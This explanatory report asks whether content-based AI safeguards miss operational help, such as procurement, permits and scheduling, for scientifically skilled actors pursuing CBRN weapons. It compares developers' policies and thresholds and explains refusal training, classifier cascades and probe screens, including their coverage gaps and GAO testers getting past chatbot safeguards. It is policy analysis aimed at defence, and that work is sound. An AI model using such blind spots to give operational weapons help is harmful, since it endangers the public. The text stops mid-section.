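# Do content-based AI refusal policies miss planning help for skilled actors?

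## The question and the terms it uses

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on almost any subject, including dangerous ones, so their developers build safeguards meant to stop people from using them to cause serious harm. The gravest cases involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In its taxonomy of protections against biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, defines a technical safeguard as an intervention that prevents users from obtaining "information, actions, or assistance" for harmful ends.

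Many safeguards are content-based, meaning they allow or block a response based mainly on what the request or answer says, rather than on who is asking or why. This works well when the content itself is dangerous, as a weapon formula is. But a large part of any project, harmful or not, consists of buying things, finding out which rules apply, setting dates and coordinating people. Do content-based safeguards overlook help with that work, and is it the help that matters most to people who already know the science?

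The answer matters because a safeguard can block every dangerous formula and still let the model help someone who does not need the formula. If this happens often, a test that checks only whether a model reveals hazardous science will overstate the model's safety. If it happens rarely, or the help is of little use, extending safeguards to cover it would burden many people who have ordinary questions about permits and deliveries, while adding little safety.

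### Technical content and operational help

Technical content is scientific or engineering information that a person needs to make or use something harmful. Operational help is non-scientific help with carrying out a plan, such as procurement, legality checks, scheduling and coordination. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a policy study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a planning phase in which a person gathers scientific concepts and laboratory techniques. According to the study, malicious actors may also research "logistical and operational information" at this stage.

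Judging a plan's technical steps takes different expertise from judging its operational elements. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, used separate panels to grade hypothetical plans. Scientists and weapons specialists rated how correct and complete the technical steps were. Researchers of terrorism and organised crime, and people with long careers in the military, intelligence or law enforcement, rated how likely the "operational (non-scientific) elements" were to succeed and how likely security forces were to step in.

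A single stage of a project can call for both technical and operational help. When acquiring resources, for example, working out what the project requires is technical, while paying for it, getting it delivered and dealing with the rules are operational. Gupta and colleagues therefore had each stage scored on both scales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, also covers both when it warns that models can help malicious actors "overcome technical and regulatory obstacles".

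Both kinds of help are dual-use, meaning they have legitimate and harmful uses. Batalis points out that harmful and legitimate projects rely on the same science. Operational questions probably overlap with innocent use even more, since importers, event organisers and laboratory managers ask them every day and the questions need not contain any hazardous science.

A threat chain is the sequence of stages from a harmful idea to its execution. In Batalis's simplified version for biology, a person forms an idea, plans the work, acquires materials, produces the agent and releases it, though in practice the steps can repeat or come in a different order. The balance of science and logistics varies between chains. The nuclear chain that Gupta and colleagues used has no production stage, and acquisition is followed by transport and crossing a border, which are largely operational. Thinking in chains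 is useful because a plan fails if any necessary stage fails, so help matters most at the stage where the person would otherwise have got stuck. That stage differs from person to person.

### Skilled actors, novices and uplift

A skilled actor, or expert, already has the technical training that a harmful project needs, while a novice has little or none. Researchers draw the boundary in different places. Gupta and colleagues required their "non-subject matter experts" in chemistry and biology to have completed at least one college-level course, and to have at most an unfinished major or minor in the field or equivalent experience. The nuclear part of the study had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. A second-year biology student could therefore count as a non-expert. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*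 that people with some university training may benefit more from AI than complete beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

"Skilled" here refers only to scientific skill. The question is worth asking because an expert in the science may be a beginner at the rest of a project. For example, a researcher with twenty years in the lab may never have filled in a customs form, because the purchasing office does it.

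Uplift is the improvement in a person's results that comes from using an AI model, compared with what the person could do without it:

uplift = result with the model − result without the model

How much uplift a model provides depends on what people can use without it. A model that states a dangerous fact provides no uplift if the same fact is on the first page of search results. Gupta and colleagues measure uplift against other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search, open literature and community forums. In their experiment, the participants without a model had a search engine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an uplift study as a systematic comparison of this kind, between people with AI access and people with a baseline such as the internet alone.

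Comparing uplift between people of different skill can also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of finishing a difficult task from 1% to 3%, and an expert's from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance has tripled and the expert's has grown by only a quarter, yet the model has added ten successes per hundred expert attempts and two per hundred novice attempts. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about states and well-resourced groups, which may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, although even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. They want evaluators to report uplift separately for each level of expertise.

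Many studies cannot do that because they recruit no experts. Gupta and colleagues deliberately left out skilled actors and gave two reasons. The first is that skilled people can already plan or carry out an attack unaided, so including them would mix existing ability with the effect of the model. The second is that most developers' safety frameworks are meant to assess whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and experts' results have no bearing on that. The second reason describes those frameworks accurately, but the first is weaker. A comparison group of equally skilled people without the model would separate existing ability from uplift, just as it does for novices. The first reason also rests on the assumption that technical knowledge determines whether a person can act, which is in dispute when the help is operational.

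### The layers of protection

Developers use several layers of safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one company's safeguards, including four layers that come up throughout this subject. A written usage policy sets out what people may and may not do with the model. Training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate models that score a request, an answer or a conversation, can block or flag material during the conversation. Developers also monitor accounts for patterns across many exchanges, and can warn the user or close the account.

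The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes other mitigations, such as removing hazardous material from training data and checking users' identities.

These layers depend on content to different degrees. A policy can forbid a purpose however the user words the request, but the software that enforces the policy has to infer that purpose, and in a single exchange it often has only the text to use. Refusals and classifiers are therefore the usual examples of content-based safeguards. Account monitoring can draw on more than one exchange. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its biological taxonomy that monitoring over time can identify users who are systematically gathering information for a weapon, even when no individual request triggers a filter.

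### Three claims

The worry about operational help bundles together three claims, and each could be true or false on its own:

1. Safeguards do not cover operational help.
2. Skilled actors need operational help more than they need technical help.
3. AI adds something here that search engines and ordinary advisers do not.

The coverage of safeguards depends on what developers have written and built, and it may differ from layer to layer. A policy might forbid every form of assistance with weapons while a classifier recognises only laboratory procedures. Operational help may also be covered. In the Forum's taxonomy, the requests that a model may be trained to refuse include those about bypassing biosecurity protocols and those about acquiring dangerous pathogens, which is at least partly an operational matter. The taxonomy also describes filters that may check for any key step in developing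 a biological weapon.

The claim about skilled actors needs a different sort of evidence, which would compare how much a model helps trained people with their technical work and how much it helps them with the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or mainly enable novices. That debate doesn't settle which kind of help matters, since experts could benefit most even if operational help contributes little. Chan and colleagues, for instance, expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and support with troubleshooting, and troubleshooting an experiment is technical work. Insiders complicate the question further, since a person with authorised access to a laboratory may have few procurement problems to solve.

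Batalis stresses that much of the scientific information a chatbot offers is already widely available elsewhere. A chatbot's contribution may be to assemble that information quickly. The US Government Accountability Office ran covert tests on four chatbots in spring 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, its published summary of the tests, reports that the information was not new but that the chatbots had put it together within hours, not weeks or months. If that is the main contribution, operational help is a natural place to look for it, because little of the information involved was ever secret.

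A model should be compared with human advisers as well as with search engines. A person who wants to know which permits apply can pay a lawyer, a customs broker or a consultant, who may know more than a model about the particular case. But these advisers cost money, and they can become suspicious, turn the client away or call the police. An experiment whose control group has only a search engine does not measure how a model compares with them.

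The practical consequences depend on which claim fails. If safeguards miss operational help but AI adds nothing to it, closing the gap would change very little, because actors could get the same help from a search or a phone call. If the help is valuable and safeguards already cover it, the task is to make those safeguards hold. If skilled actors mostly want technical help, the current emphasis on dangerous science is better justified than critics suppose, for experts as well as novices.

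### Coverage gaps and robustness failures

A coverage gap is a failure in which a safeguard misses harmful help that its makers did not design it to detect. A robustness failure is one in which the safeguard detects a harmful request but fails to block it.

A household smoke alarm illustrates the difference between a coverage gap and a robustness failure. The alarm has a coverage gap if there is carbon monoxide in the house, because it works as designed but its maker designed it only for smoke. A stronger battery or a louder siren would not help, so the house needs another kind of detector. A robustness failure occurs when the alarm detects smoke and sounds, but somebody silences it and goes on frying. The remedy in that case is an alarm that is harder to switch off.

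AI developers look for the two problems in different ways. In *Frontier Mitigations*, the Frontier Model Forum describes developers generating diverse test cases to find "coverage gaps" in individual safeguards. It treats robustness as how consistently safeguards perform across different inputs and how much effort it takes to get around them. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, says developers should first state what their safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the threat actors they have in mind. Only then should they test the safeguards and collect evidence that they are effective. If the stated requirement mentions only hazardous science, or only novices, a safeguard can pass every test against it and still not cover operational help for skilled actors.

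The distinction also determines how strongly a failed safeguard supports the claim that operational help goes uncovered. In each of the GAO tests, the investigators' requests triggered safeguards, such as denials and account suspensions, which the investigators then got past. Those are robustness failures, and they count somewhat against a coverage gap for those requests, because a safeguard has to recognise a request before it can react to it.

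When a safeguard does not block a request, the reason is harder to determine. Its designers may never have considered that kind of request, or may have decided that blocking it would stop too many innocent users. They may also have meant to block it, but the classifier missed it. An outsider sees the model answer in all three cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what the developer meant to cover, but the AI Security Institute accepts that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive and that developers need not share them with everyone.

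## What usage policies and safety thresholds cover

Besides a usage policy, an AI developer may publish a model specification, which sets out how the model should respond, and a safety framework, which commits the developer to stronger safeguards once a model gains certain capabilities. In any of these documents, the developer can define a prohibition by subject matter, activity or user intent, and the choice affects how much operational help the prohibition covers.

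Suppose a library wants to keep burglars from using its reading room. It could ban books about locks, a rule about subject matter, but that would inconvenience locksmiths, and a burglar could still use a street map and a bus timetable. It could ban planning burglaries, a rule about an activity. That would cover the map and the timetable, but the librarian would have to work out what each reader with a map is doing. Or it could ban anyone who means to steal, but then the librarian would have to guess at motives.

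### Acquisition and planning in usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits CBRN weapons mostly by listing activities. Users may not design, make, acquire, test, deploy or "plan the deployment of" such weapons, their precursors or their delivery mechanisms. For weapons of every kind, Anthropic also forbids illegal acquisition and evading regulatory controls on buying or transferring them, "including licensing or export controls".

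This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The April 2026 text in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) already banned circumventing regulatory controls to acquire weapons or their precursors. Its clause on CBRN weapons covered synthesising or developing them, and the November clause also covers acquisition and planning.

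Several of Anthropic's other prohibitions cover operational help that involves no science, such as producing falsified licences, misrepresenting professional credentials, giving material support to violent extremists and tracking people's movements without their consent. These prohibitions apply regardless of the type of weapon, and also when no weapon is involved.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, are much shorter on the subject. They ban "weapons development, procurement, or use" for both conventional weapons and CBRNE (the E stands for explosives). They name procurement but not planning, although the bans on weapons use, terrorism and violence presumably cover planning too. Evading an export control would count as an illicit activity, which OpenAI also prohibits. The company's changelog suggests that it once had separate content rules and dropped them.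 OpenAI added content guidelines in 2021, adopted "an outcomes-based approach" in October 2022, and merged its content and use-case policies in February 2023.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) comes closest to a content rule, because most of what it forbids is "generating or distributing content" of certain kinds, though the test is usually what the content facilitates. The policy does not name CBRN weapons, but they would fall under its bans on content that facilitates terrorism, violence or illegal activity. Its example of illegal activity is giving instructions for "synthesising or accessing" illegal or regulated substances, goods or services, which covers both technical help (synthesis) and largely operational help (access). In a help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google says it looks for "activity and behavior that suggest misuse", which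 is broader than looking for forbidden text.

### The instructions OpenAI gives its models

A usage policy binds the user, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes what the model should do when a user ignores the policy. The *Model Spec* is a public document that combines general principles with sample conversations. In its "red-line principles", OpenAI commits that its models should never be used to facilitate severe harms, including terrorism, acts of violence and the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. "Facilitate" is broad enough to cover a delivery schedule for an attack as well as a laboratory protocol. The more detailed rules include a content rule, "Don't provide information hazards", which covers dangerous knowledge, and an activity rule, "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior", which covers conduct.

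In one of OpenAI's sample conversations for the information-hazards rule, a user asks whether a particular pathogen is on a US government control list, and OpenAI marks a direct factual answer as correct. An honest laboratory manager has to be able to ask this, and the answer gives an attacker very little because the list is public. In another sample, a user asks how to turn a tiny quantity of a pathogen into a larger one, and OpenAI wants a flat refusal. OpenAI explains the refusal by citing malicious intent, which the model can only infer from the wording of the question. The third sample concerns a bomb, and the answer that OpenAI marks as a violation covers acquisition first and then assembly.

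One of OpenAI's rules forbids the model to correct harmful instructions that users supply or to fill in missing parts. This rule is particularly relevant to skilled actors, because someone who already knows the science and has most of a plan would want exactly that help. OpenAI leaves further precautions, such as monitoring for unusual activity, to other systems, since the model "will often not have sufficient context at its disposal" to judge misuse.

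OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The guidance now follows five values, including harm minimisation, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A new subsection covers how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend.

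The revision may matter for operational help, because a question about delivery dates contains nothing hazardous and only its context or likely consequences could justify withholding help. But the guidance on context concerns people's preferences as well as their intentions, and much of its purpose is to make the model more useful to them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the red lines were unchanged and the document as a whole was similar in practice. He did note a new instruction that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly.

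| Document | Date | How the main prohibition is defined | Acquisition | Planning | Evading regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | In force 12 November 2026 | Activity | Named | Named | Named |
| OpenAI, usage policies | In force 20 November 2026 | Activity | Named | Implied by bans on weapons use and violence | Implied by ban on illicit activities |
| Google, prohibited use policy | Last modified 17 December 2024 | Content that facilitates an activity | Named, for illegal or regulated goods | Implied by bans on facilitating violence and terrorism | Implied by ban on breaking the law |
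| OpenAI, Model Spec red lines | October 2025, unchanged in October 2026 | Outcome that the model facilitates | Implied | Implied | Implied |

### Where the written rules depend on intent

Developers' written policies cover some operational help, so it is mostly wrong to say that those policies overlook it. All three companies name acquisition in some form, and the Frontier Model Forum's shared taxonomy of biological safeguards also lists it among the requests that a model may learn to refuse. Only Anthropic's weapons rules name planning. None of the companies mentions scheduling or coordination in connection with weapons, so such help has to come under planning, use or facilitation.

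The wording covers steps that are lawful in themselves less reliably. Google's example covers illegal or regulated goods, and Anthropic's general rule on weapons covers illegal acquisition. But a harmful project also includes many steps that are legal on their own, such as booking a delivery or asking how long a permit takes. A rule against illegal acquisition does not cover these steps, but a rule against facilitating violence does if somebody knows they serve a violent purpose.

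Anthropic leaves the word "illegally" out of its clause on CBRN weapons, which closes that gap in the written policy. Read literally, however, the clause bans acquiring any precursor of a chemical weapon, and some precursors are ordinary industrial chemicals that factories buy by the tonne. Anthropic cannot mean to ban those purchases, and it explains that its prohibitions do not shut out any industry as such. A purchase breaks the rule only because of its purpose. Yet the clause does not mention intent, although other Anthropic rules do, including one on deceptive products made "with the intent of causing emotional harm". The verbs in the weapons clause only imply a purpose, so anyone who applies it to an ordinary purchase has to judge the buyer's intent from other information.

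Legality checks raise the same difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict legal advice in order to protect the person who receives it. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review individual legal advice before a business passes it on, but exempts general explanations of what a law says. OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved when tools offer tailored advice that requires a licence. Neither rule concerns weapons. A question about which permits apply breaches policy only when it is part of a prohibited project.

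Developers can take some account of who is asking and why. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which life scientists and security researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners. Google reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. These arrangements loosen the rules for people with good reasons but do not identify malicious users. Anthropic also warns that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so its software can block requests that its policy allows, and readers cannot work out the limits of one from the other.

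### Whose abilities the safety thresholds describe

Usage policies prohibit the same acts for everyone, regardless of expertise. Under a safety framework, by contrast, a developer tests whether a model could give a certain kind of person a certain kind of help. If it could, the developer must add safeguards before releasing the model widely. The kind of person chosen therefore influences when the safeguards are added and whom the developer has in mind when designing and testing them.

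Gupta and colleagues compare the wording of several frameworks. Amazon's threshold refers to a "non-subject matter expert", OpenAI's to "novice actors", and Anthropic's to people with an undergraduate-level background. Google DeepMind describes actors by their resources rather than education, and includes those with medium resources. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST refers to "non-experts" and, in an appendix, to a lone actor. The comparison cites a 2023 version of Anthropic's policy and a 2024 version of Google DeepMind's, both of which the companies have since revised. By July 2026 Anthropic listed thresholds for chemical and biological weapons production in its main scaling policy, and assessed radiological and nuclear threats under a separate compliance framework.

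Gupta and colleagues also compared which stages of a project the frameworks cover, and these clearly include operational work. OpenAI lists ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Anthropic refers to the ability to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, and Google DeepMind to "development, preparation, execution". A developer that tested only laboratory knowledge would leave out stages that its own framework covers. The range of people the frameworks cover is narrower than the range of stages.

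Some frameworks have a higher threshold for more capable actors. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the High level covers models that could help novices with a basic relevant background create known biological or chemical threats. The next level, Critical, covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process without a human. Anthropic's 2025 policy also had two levels, a lower one for help to people with basic technical backgrounds and a higher one for help to state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. The higher level counted speeding up existing work as well as designing new weapons.

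Neither of OpenAI's two levels covers a trained scientist who wants to produce a known agent and has trouble with procurement, because that person is not a novice and is not inventing anything. Anthropic's higher level comes closer, since speeding up an existing process could include its logistics, but Anthropic wrote it with state programmes in mind rather than individuals.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has a wider definition. It counts a model as a CBRN risk if the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they can achieve, and it includes acquisition among the relevant stages. Helping a skilled actor who has trouble obtaining materials fits this definition. However, the Code lets companies set their own thresholds, so a company can still test for the risk with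 novices despite the broad definition.

The gap between the levels matters less than it may seem in one respect, because a developer that has switched on its safeguards applies them to every user by default, expert or not. Anthropic and OpenAI both switched on their stronger biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, so the novice threshold no longer delays safeguards for their leading models. The threshold can still affect what the safeguards are designed to stop. If designers imagine someone who needs the whole recipe, they will probably focus on the recipe and not test for people who need none of it.

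### The case for centring on novices

Gupta and colleagues left skilled people out of their study because they are already capable and the frameworks focus on people whom a model newly enables. The second reason is stronger than the paper shows. People with a few college science courses far outnumber people with doctorates in the relevant specialities. If a model made even a small fraction of the larger group capable of an attack, it could add more potential attackers than there now are among the specialists. Specialists also tend to work in institutions that vet and supervise them, while novices working at home have no such oversight.

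Novices are also easier to study. More than 2,000 people registered for Gupta and colleagues' experiment, and the researchers could not have found that many weapons scientists. They needed the specialists they did find to grade the plans.

Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners from the chemical, biological and radiological parts of the study, because somebody with no technical background cannot turn a model's instructions into action and faces "compounding barriers across every stage". They wanted novices who knew just enough to use the help. Testing this group is a sensible way to look for a change from incapable to capable, if scientific knowledge is what makes the difference.

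The hardest part of setting a threshold for experts is deciding where to put it. Almost any useful tool makes an expert more productive, including tools like spreadsheets that don't need weapons safeguards. Whether a model enables someone to do something they couldn't do before is a fairly clear test, but there is no similarly clear line for how much faster it must make an expert. If any time saved counted, every good model would be classified as dangerous, and developers would either restrict all of them or, more likely, stop taking the threshold seriously.

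### Capable at one stage, blocked at another

The reply to this case begins from the threat chain. A person may be entirely capable of the scientific stages and still fail at one of the others, and it is misleading to call that person "already capable" of the whole. Suppose that a project succeeds only if both its technical and its operational work succeed, and that the two are independent. Then:

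chance of success = chance of technical success × chance of operational success

If a model improves the chance of operational success by some amount, the overall chance of success rises by that amount multiplied by the chance of technical success. This increase is close to zero for a novice who would almost certainly fail in the laboratory, but nearly the full improvement for an expert who would almost certainly succeed there. A study that recruits only novices is therefore poorly suited to detecting the value of operational help.

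This depends on assumptions that can fail. An insider, for instance, may have no operational problem for a model to solve. Stages also affect one another, since a good chemist may know which supplies can be substituted and so acquire them more easily. And someone blocked at a stage may lack money, a licence or a trustworthy accomplice rather than information a chatbot can supply.

Gupta and colleagues accept part of the reply in the nuclear case. They set no minimum education there because, they argue, the main danger is the illicit acquisition and smuggling of fissile material, which "does not map to any standard academic curriculum". If physics courses do not measure a person's ability to smuggle, they cannot show that a physicist has that ability either. Gupta and colleagues still cap participants' training in nuclear science, which excludes physicists from an exercise where their physics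 would have been of limited use.

Nuclear trafficking cases also show people passing one stage and failing at a later one. In the dataset that Gupta and colleagues used, the material was recovered in 19 of 23 known thefts or unauthorised transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials, so the people who took it had managed to get it but not to keep it. A smuggler who succeeded completely might never enter the dataset, so the true failure rate is probably lower. The count also doesn't show how much scientific training the people involved had.

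The reply is weaker for chemical and biological weapons. Gupta and colleagues judge that technical uplift matters more for these weapons, while operational uplift matters more for nuclear smuggling. They have not measured this in experts, but their judgment fits the general view that laboratory work in biology is difficult. Operational help could still matter for the minority who can already do that work, and a threshold based on the majority would not identify them.

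Developers can still ask who is newly enabled. A scientist who could not get past procurement without a model, but can with one, has been newly enabled, just like a student who learned the chemistry from it. The policy question in the frameworks therefore covers experts too, and excludes only people who would have succeeded anyway. Scientific training is a rough guide to who those people are. Developers could base a threshold on whether, at each stage, a model gets someone through who would otherwise have stopped there, assuming they can manage the other stages. This would leave out an expert who merely saves an afternoon, but it would be more expensive to test because each stage needs its own participants and its own comparison group without the model.

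## How models and classifiers decide what to refuse

Software usually has to apply a developer's written policy within seconds. In a typical system, a classifier may score the request before the model answers. The model's training then influences how much of the request it answers. A classifier may also score the answer as the model writes it, and a suspicious exchange can go to a slower, more accurate reviewer, usually another model. The user gets a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal, and the developer may also flag the account.

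Some systems switch to a weaker model instead. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on certain topics. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, lists biology, chemistry and cybersecurity among the topics that Fable 5's classifiers flag.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a model on examples of the behavior they want, including refusals, and then use reinforcement learning to reward the answers that people or other models prefer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this training changes a model's surface behavior but not its underlying capabilities.

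*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3. Each safety-related prompt belonged to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category had a written specification of what counts as a safe answer. The model received the specification with the prompt and reasoned about both before answering, and a judge model discarded the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone.

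Under those rules, the model refused prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so, and complied with all others. The decision depended on the prompt's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues call this approach brittle, especially for dual-use subjects, where a student and an attacker can ask the same question and the developer must refuse both or answer both.

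### From the request's intent to the answer's content

OpenAI's replacement, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is called safe completion. It mainly tests whether the answer is safe, whatever the request seems to intend. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one score measures how safe the answer is and another how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is their product:

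reward = helpfulness × safety

In a hypothetical example, a full answer to a dual-use question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a general explanation 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the general explanation.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The main question is now whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which OpenAI calls meaningful facilitation. Graders consider procedural guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and ideation, among other things. Procedural guidance could include logistics, but Yuan and colleagues do not mention procurement or scheduling by name. They describe safe answers as "non-operational", meaning too general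 to act on, but an answer can be too general because it leaves out technical details, so the term does not refer specifically to logistics.

This test works better for dangerous science than for logistics. A model can make an answer about laboratory work safer by keeping it general, and the user still learns something, but a vague delivery date is useless.

OpenAI kept one rule that depends on intent. If a user clearly says they want to cause harm, the model should refuse, even if it would otherwise be allowed to answer. This rule matters particularly for operational help because it gives the model a reason to refuse an ordinary question.

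To test the method, Yuan and colleagues sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic and had each model answer every prompt four times. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. Because the two models differ in many ways, the researchers also compared a pair that differed only in safety training. In that comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts but made little difference on malicious ones, so some of GPT-5's advantage probably came from other improvements.

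On 620 prompts about biological risk, the matched models were about equally safe, and the one trained on safe completions was more helpful. GPT-5's mistakes were also milder, with 14.7% of its unsafe biology answers carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automated grading. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe and 85% of o3's.

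These results are good evidence that the change improved the handling of sensitive requests. They provide little evidence about ordinary-looking requests, because the researchers drew their prompts from traffic that already had some connection to safety.

### Classifiers built from written lists

A separate classifier checks the model's work. The method in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a "constitution", here a plain-language list of the classes of content the classifier should allow or block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives college chemistry homework as an example of allowed content and the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals as an example of blocked content.

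Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse, to write many requests and answers for every class on the list. According to the research paper behind the announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), another model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples to make them more varied, and fine-tune language models to tell permitted content from forbidden content. To reduce false alarms, they add a fixed set of harmless queries written by a contractor.

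A classifier built this way depends heavily on which classes its constitution lists. If the constitution has a class for dangerous synthesis but none for transport, the training data will contain no examples of harmful transport questions, though the classifier might still generalise to them.

Two of Anthropic's descriptions suggest that its list was mostly scientific in 2025. The company built its prototype "to identify and block specific scientific knowledge" related to CBRN harms. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) says that the classifiers on the company's most capable models blocked "a narrow class of potentially harmful information", while a separate team monitored all its models for misuse. This suggests that Anthropic deliberately left a gap in what the classifiers covered, although the narrow class could include some advice on acquisition.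 Anthropic can extend the constitution quickly, so the 2025 descriptions may be out of date.

A constitution can also list content that the classifier should allow. The openly available classifier described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is meant to allow legitimate contexts, including legal discussion and compliance review. Its developers train it on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. Protecting compliance questions is sensible, but a difference in intent is hard to show in a training example unless the text mentions it.

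### A quick screen and a slower review

Anthropic's first classifiers scored requests and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing. This change made the system harder to defeat but increased the computation the safeguards needed by about half.

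To reduce compute, the researchers run a lightweight screen on all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. Because a flag from the screen triggers a second review rather than an immediate refusal, the screen can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

In the final version the screen is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the model already computes while writing:

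probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* stands for the model's internal activations, *w* for the weights the probe has learned and *b* for a constant. The function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the totals over consecutive words or word fragments so that one odd word cannot cause a whole answer to be flagged.

According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges but the whole system flags only 0.05%, so the second review clears roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges that reach it. Google studied a similar design for Gemini in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where a probe handles the clear cases and a larger, more expensive language model handles those between two thresholds. *Exstill* (2026), a processor design paper that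 surveys these systems, puts the share sent to the larger model at about 8%, and the total cost at roughly a fiftieth of using that model on everything.

The stronger classifier receives only what the screen has flagged, so it cannot catch what the screen misses. In an earlier version, Cunningham and colleagues set the screen's threshold so that it would flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal attack tests. This does not show whether the screen would flag kinds of help that the tests left out.

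Computing costs are no longer much of an obstacle to screening more kinds of request, since Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds only about 1% to them. False alarms are probably a greater obstacle.

### What changed in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage review for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Fast classifiers first determine whether a conversation concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a "safety reasoner", a model trained for this work, matches the response against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations and can pause an answer midway while another check runs. It first deployed that safeguard with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

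Sorting requests by subject is an efficient way to find dangerous science. It is less suited to logistics, because a request about freight for a harmful project has the same subject as any other request about freight.

OpenAI places extra restrictions on some biological and chemical help, and its examples are all technical, such as troubleshooting experiments, improving methods and scaling up processes. Trained people are more likely than novices to do this work, so the restrictions are relevant to skilled actors too. Vetted research organisations can apply for fewer restrictions.

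According to the card, OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about violence and self-harm in which the user's intent could be recognized only from the whole conversation. It found significant gains over earlier models, and it has a further safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra acts more safely than its predecessor when users ask it to carry out harmful tasks, including help with planning violent attacks. Planning an attack is largely operational, so OpenAI's safety work covers more than dangerous science. However, these results are for violence in general and may not carry over to CBRN projects, where the planning can look more like ordinary laboratory administration.

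For users it has flagged as high risk, OpenAI also has a stricter setting in which the model withholds a wider range of dual-use help. The same question can then get different answers depending on who asks, which would be impossible with a purely content-based safeguard.

According to the card, OpenAI built its current biological safeguards mainly for its High threshold, which covers novices. It has started preparing for the Critical threshold, which covers experts, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. The bottlenecks it plans to monitor are creative ideation, novel design, laboratory assistance, "operational assistance" and laboratory automation. OpenAI does not define operational assistance, but listing it separately from laboratory work suggests that the company thinks it could matter to experts. The list is part of a plan for future safeguards and does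 not measure how much such assistance would help experts.

### Why an ordinary question carries little evidence

A message is evidence of bad intent only if malicious people are more likely to send it than everyone else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, expresses this in terms of odds:

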